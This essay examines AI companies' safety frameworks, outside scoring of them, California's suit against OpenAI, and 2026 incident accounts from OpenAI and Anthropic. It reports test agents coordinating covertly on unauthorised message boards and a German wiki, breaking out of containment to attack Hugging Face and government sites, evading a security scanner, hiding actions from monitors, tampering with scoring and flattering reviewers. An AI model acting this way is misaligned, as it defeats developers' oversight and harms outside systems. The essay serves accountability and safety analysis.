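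The research version of the classifiers that Anthropic described in early 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and slightly increased how often it refused ordinary requests. The cost for Opus 4 may have been quite different. An outsider can confirm that the classifiers exist by trying to get past them, and Anthropic pays people who succeed. It is much harder for an outsider to test whether the company would detect someone trying to steal the model's weights.

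OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, which led to some safeguards, is a partial example of a company following its policy to its own disadvantage. So are the training pauses and the withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra later in 2026. In all such cases, it is hard to know what the company would have done without a policy. A developer that delays a model after embarrassing publicity may have been following its framework or protecting its reputation. The strongest evidence would be a release that a company postponed because of a test result that nobody outside knew about. Outsiders would seldom hear of such a delay, so the public record probably understates how often companies comply to their own disadvantage, and it presumably understates breaches too, because some go undetected.

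### What California has done

In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex. After the attack on Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued OpenAI on 16 November.

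The attack did not trigger the reporting duty in California's new AI law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

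The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older statutes. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though this passage of the complaint does not name the policies. The Unfair Competition Law covers fraudulent and unfair business practices, so the state may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, without proving that it broke its framework. This could become the more practical way to enforce safety promises, because it covers anything a company tells the public, not just the document it chose for legal compliance.

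The penalties California seeks from OpenAI are smaller per violation than those under the AI law, which can reach $1 million for a single violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so it would have to prove 200 violations by both to reach $1 million. A court could count thousands of violations if it treats each misled customer as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests models, and either could matter far more than the fines.

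According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, anyone checking the company from public documents could have known about no more than a third of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor.

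Even the state has had trouble getting details. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and it told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports since the attack, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's allegations are one side's account, and no court had ruled on any of them when it filed suit.

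### Scoring what companies write

Several groups have tried to score developers systematically. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score on each criterion, along with the passages that supported the score and a suggestion for improvement.

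Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The median fell furthest below this best case on governance (20% against 75%), perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. For important decisions such as pausing, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make a commitment almost impossible to breach.

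These scores measure only text, so a company could triple the median score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without running any more tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work from which they took their criteria, so a low score partly means that a framework differs from their own idea of a good one.

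The scores may also be poor predictors of which companies are accused of breaking promises. A precise limit, like xAI's on dishonesty, is easy to breach and to check. A company that promises to manage risk "as appropriate" will rarely face a complaint, and a company with no framework can't break one. Counting alleged breaches would make Mistral, which has published no full framework, look better than Anthropic.

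### Scoring what companies did

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

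A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of security. Some companies that scored zero may have weak defences, while others may keep quiet about theirs to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore measures what companies disclose about their conduct, which may differ from both their written policies and what they actually do. Because its rubric has nothing in common with Stelling's, its average and Stelling's median don't together show that companies keep half their promises but make only a fifth of the promises they should.

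The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on a mix of their documents and their conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Two of the domains come fairly close to separating text from practice, since one covers safety frameworks and the other covers the risk assessments that companies have carried out.

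| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessments carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

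Companies with better documents generally got better grades for their assessments too. Good frameworks may lead to good testing, or careful companies may do both well. The pattern could also come from the grading, since the same seven people graded both domains, and a reviewer who admires a company's framework may judge its test results more kindly.

Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, it would have kept its C+. Evidence collection also ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so the index can't reflect what it revealed about OpenAI's testing.

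The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not a neutral grader. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can lose marks on these for disagreeing with the institute, however carefully it tests its models. These are two of 37 indicators, and the ranking would probably be the same without them.

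The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made these promises depend on what competitors do. This finding is easier to check because it rests on published text. Reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost". They also recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before using a model broadly within the company.

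### Reviewers with access

Outside reviewers have so far published more about risks and incidents than about compliance. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review tests a company's reasoning, which may be more valuable than checking its paperwork, but doesn't establish whether staff followed each step of the policy. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic did promise a third-party review of compliance about once a year, limited to its main procedural commitments. Reviewers checking compliance could find that an evaluation finished three days late, but they might not notice that it was too weak.

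In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. None of the disputed cases came to light through an embedded evaluator, but one could have settled several of them within a day by checking which model Deep Think was running on, whether OpenAI had assigned Astra's risk tiers without publishing them, and what OpenAI's July tests implied about the Critical level. Both companies promised access, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators were also free to publish unwelcome answers. Gujarat's auditors had access to the factories they audited, but that alone did not keep them honest while the factories chose and paid them.

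Better auditing would not fix a weak policy. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. She would prefer a system like American accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. Dean Ball, whom she cites as an opponent of detailed rules, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define good standards. An expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, but it would still need to know which tests reveal a dangerous capability. At present, most of the people who have run such tests work for the developers or under contract to them.

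## AI developers' incident reports and staff accounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission during testing. Both companies then described what their staff had noticed and decided in the preceding months, and some OpenAI employees gave reporters a less flattering account. All of these people have something at stake, but they know things that can't be learned from frameworks and system cards.

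### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident is mostly about the agents, but it also gives the dates when people at the company received new information and describes what they did next.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What happened to the work |
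|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw disallowed internet access | It continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test and found that agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal system | They took the system offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
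| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of a break-in at Hugging Face and asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected | It continued |
| 19–20 July | Responders investigated a new alert and connected it to Hugging Face | They stopped the test |

OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the problem in May or say whom it told. The team may have had no power to stop the work, or it may not have thought the work should stop.

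The responders on 27 June had more information. They knew that agents meant to work separately were communicating, and they could at least have recommended stopping the test. They saw no need to, so it kept running. The burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to interrupt it, as it had been on the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch.

The responders may have taken the activity for part of the exercise, since a hacking test is meant to produce hacking. Their handling of it looks careless in hindsight, but a fair judgment would depend on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. They also couldn't foresee how large the problem would become. By the end, according to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them had joined the attack.

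The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had found a serious compromise by then. To resume the evaluations, they only had to close the security holes they knew about and report one to the software's maker. Nobody seems to have had to show that the same models wouldn't look for another way out. The repair, an example of single-loop learning, took two days, and the agents exploited a new fault on the third. They were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

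OpenAI says the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or realise why the agents' messages mattered. But its responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Such information can fail to reach leaders without anyone hiding it, as at NASA before Challenger.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it writes "should have".

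OpenAI took several more days after 20 July to stop the models. By 23 July it had reports that all work on the family of models behind the attack had shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another version that staff had since found. A company that wants to stop a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of where the model is running.

### A research finding or a security incident

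Another group of OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose this. SiliconANGLE dates the agents' first successful edit to 24 May. Someone on OpenAI's network began browsing the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that a person at OpenAI found the agents and stopped them, almost a month before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face.

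OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards. If so, the people who noticed something odd in May may have seen it as an interesting result, while the responders in June saw a hacking test behaving as a hacking test would. Neither view gave anyone a reason to stop the work. The mismatch resembles the one between the units Snook studied that were operating over Iraq.

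This explanation is plausible but also convenient, because it implies that the failure was a classification error and that nobody weighed safety against anything else.

### What two employees said they were told

Two employees gave the New York Times a different account in an article that DT Next reprinted. Months before the attack, they had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

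The Times attributes the warning to messages its reporters saw, which are better evidence than a recollection. It is less clear whether they also saw the reply. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. His quoted remarks don't address the emails directly.

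OpenAI's own post confirms the employees' claim that there was a gap in monitoring. Before the attack, the company had automated monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations in question.

If the exchange happened as they describe, it is the most direct evidence of production pressure at an AI developer in 2026. It also fits the theory that cheating is calculated better than it fits the theories of drift, because somebody chose to keep to the schedule after being warned of the danger. But the executives may have thought the risk was small, and if nobody asked how many days better monitoring would take, they could hardly have weighed that risk against the delay.

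Anonymous testimony of this kind can establish that someone gave a warning, but not how good the warning was compared with others. Large companies receive many complaints about safety, and reporters looked for this one after the attack. A fair comparison would include warnings from the same months that were not followed by harm, and the same applies to Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle. The Times acknowledges in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

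An older case suggests that the schedule had mattered before. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that employees had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. The company was then using an earlier version of its framework, so the case is a limited guide to its present practice.

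Named outside researchers described a similar reception. Staff of the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July 2026 that they had found a way into its systems. According to messages seen by the Times, the chief information security officer first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, said that his report stalled in the official programme until he contacted the security chief and friends at the company. They were all responsive, which suggests that the formal channel caused the delay.

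Employees can also report problems formally under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, which covers violations of law and "intentional violations" of company policies on AI safety. Most of the departures from procedure that Rasmussen, Snook and Vaughan describe would not count, because nobody intends to break a rule. An employee who thinks the monitoring is inadequate may have no violation to report. The policy does invite people to report when they are unsure, so the narrow definition matters less if managers take that invitation seriously.

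### Anthropic's overloaded review

At Anthropic, the pressure was on the review of environments, the simulated tasks the company uses in training its models. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat, for example by rewarding an answer that fools the grader. Automated monitors look for such faults, and a person decides what to do about each environment they flag. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

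Staff could stop work when they saw a reason to. In February they discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because it had begun writing comments to please an imagined reviewer. They went back to a version from before this behavior appeared and changed the training environments.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked each environment's owners to test and repair it. A repaired environment had to pass the new review before it could be used in another training run. Over 10% of the environments in use had problems, ranging from rewards for cheating to tasks that didn't work.

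Managers at the carmaker Repenning and Sterman studied rarely achieved anything like this. Anthropic may have succeeded partly because its overload was visible, with faulty environments piling up faster than people could fix them. In the invented example of the 8-hour review, the overload was harder to see because reviewers kept their queue empty by doing less on each item.

There are signs of the second pattern as well. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It doesn't say whether those reviewers were short of time. The monitors may instead have raised too many false alarms. If only one flag in five were real, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 80% of the time and would seldom learn of the mistakes. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should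 help in either case but will lengthen the review queue.

The company also tested whether the gate was useful. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave as much. This is useful evidence that reviewing environments can prevent harm. But the test used only faulty environments, so it can't show how much damage results when a few get past review, which is Anthropic's actual situation.

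In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside firm had left the internet connected during a test. The evaluations dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, but Anthropic found the incidents only in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The company didn't know about them before then, so it couldn't have decided to stop. For most evaluations, it had been checking a sample of records after the fact.

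Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The company writes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had left the same gap. Both companies were running tests for dangerous abilities with safeguards removed and with less monitoring than much of their ordinary work received. People may have worried less about these tests because they were safety work.

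Within days, Anthropic looked for a failure of its own like a rival's. This is an encouraging exception to the pattern in the railroad data, which suggested that companies pay little attention to other companies' accidents when they consider their own record normal. Anthropic has since also asked its testing partners to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable. The hacking test at OpenAI had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

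### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's most important organisational change was to make pausing the default when staff are unsure about a severe alert. Its monitors now page security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it.

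This rule would have reversed the default on 27 June. The responders would have had to pause the test unless they could show within half an hour that nothing was wrong. Something was wrong, so they should have paused it two weeks before the attack. Like a climber's turnaround time, the condition for stopping is set before anyone has a particular test to protect.

OpenAI's broader commitment is still to slow or stop development whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. That commitment doesn't require the company to act if it can't tell whether the risk is unacceptable.

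Pressure can still affect how staff apply the 30-minute rule. Someone has to decide which alerts are most severe, and responders who want to keep a run going can wrongly conclude that an alert is false. Anthropic's reviewers made that mistake even without a deadline. OpenAI could check for it by having someone outside the launch team review a sample of the alerts responders dismissed.

The rule also doesn't cover restarting, although the decision on 7 July did as much damage as the one on 27 June. In August, OpenAI was still working on that part. It planned to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents communicating without permission or trying to get around a boundary, as well as which teams must take part in a response and who may pause work or approve a restart. If people follow them, these plans address the gap between researchers and security staff.

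OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the lack of an alert was only part of the problem, because the company had carried on after receiving an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

When an internal model found a way around a security scanner, OpenAI paused the model's use within the company and turned incidents of this kind into tests for later models. These tests are a way to keep lessons after the people who learned them leave. A test that runs automatically is harder to forget than a memo, although it protects only against similar incidents.

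Fortune (2026) reported that the new controls add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. A stage that used to take ten weeks would take twelve on the same machines. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That was a one-time expense, but the extra computing for training recurs with every model. Rasmussen would have expected managers to start looking for savings in the controls once the attack was no longer news.

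### The first test of the new rule

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing work in research clusters where models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

On 20 September another internal model got past the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

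If this alert was among the most severe, the responders should have paused the run within 45 minutes of the model's first move, and they were about two hours late. The 30-minute rule would then have failed in its first publicly known test, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced it. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that the missing shutdown confused the staff. They may have believed that the run had already stopped, much as the operators at Three Mile Island thought their valve had closed. A drill that deliberately disabled the automatic stop would probably have revealed the weakness.

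The response in September was much better than in July, though. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery, and for 12 before anyone stopped the test. In September, the whole episode lasted less than three hours, and the model did no known damage. OpenAI also made a different decision about restarting, ending that training run for good and pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second such pause in three months.

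Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. In July, it had resumed after two days of repairs. This time, besides repairing the fault, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and researchers gave them code and hints to strengthen their attempts. The agents found new flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also added two separate barriers, either of which would have blocked the September access.

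There is some evidence of learning, including from a near miss. Airlines seem to learn from near misses only when the danger is obvious, and by September it was obvious in this case too. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing further incidents, some involving American government data, while a Senate investigation was under way. A similar near miss in a year with fewer incidents and less scrutiny would be a better test.

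On 28 September the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. In the employees' account, executives had heard a warning from staff earlier in the year but prioritized the schedule. This time they acted on the warning, although it meant giving up much more. One decision can't show that the change will last, and the executives also had far more reason to worry about another public failure. But staff who saw this may be more willing to speak up about the next model.

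### How much outsiders can confirm

OpenAI's report is most believable where it embarrasses the company, which had little to gain by inventing the on-call advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. The report's explanations deserve more caution, because advisers working with the company's lawyers helped with the investigation, and some of the dates could matter in court. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined the incident independently, but they studied the models' behaviour. The public still depends largely on OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times for an account of what the staff knew and decided.

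How quickly OpenAI tells outsiders about incidents has varied. In July it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The wiki incident stayed private for weeks. Australian authorities learned only in September that an agent had got around restrictions on a government health-statistics site in June. OpenAI published its account of the September escape within five days. This is a better sign than the July disclosure, because no outsider is known to have noticed the escape.

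OpenAI was slower to announce that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened and too late for anyone to question the conditions for restarting. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases were found by searching old records, so the total is a poor measure of whether the agents' behaviour was getting worse.

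METR and Redwood also published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards on 22 October. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That weakness matters for the 30-minute rule because the 30 minutes can't begin if responders never receive an alert. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

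Anthropic's terms for outsiders changed in the same month. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers have to take the report's description of daily practice on trust.

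Five days earlier, Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. METR could use that access to randomly sample the flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed, have someone else examine the flagged environments, and publish how many were faulty.
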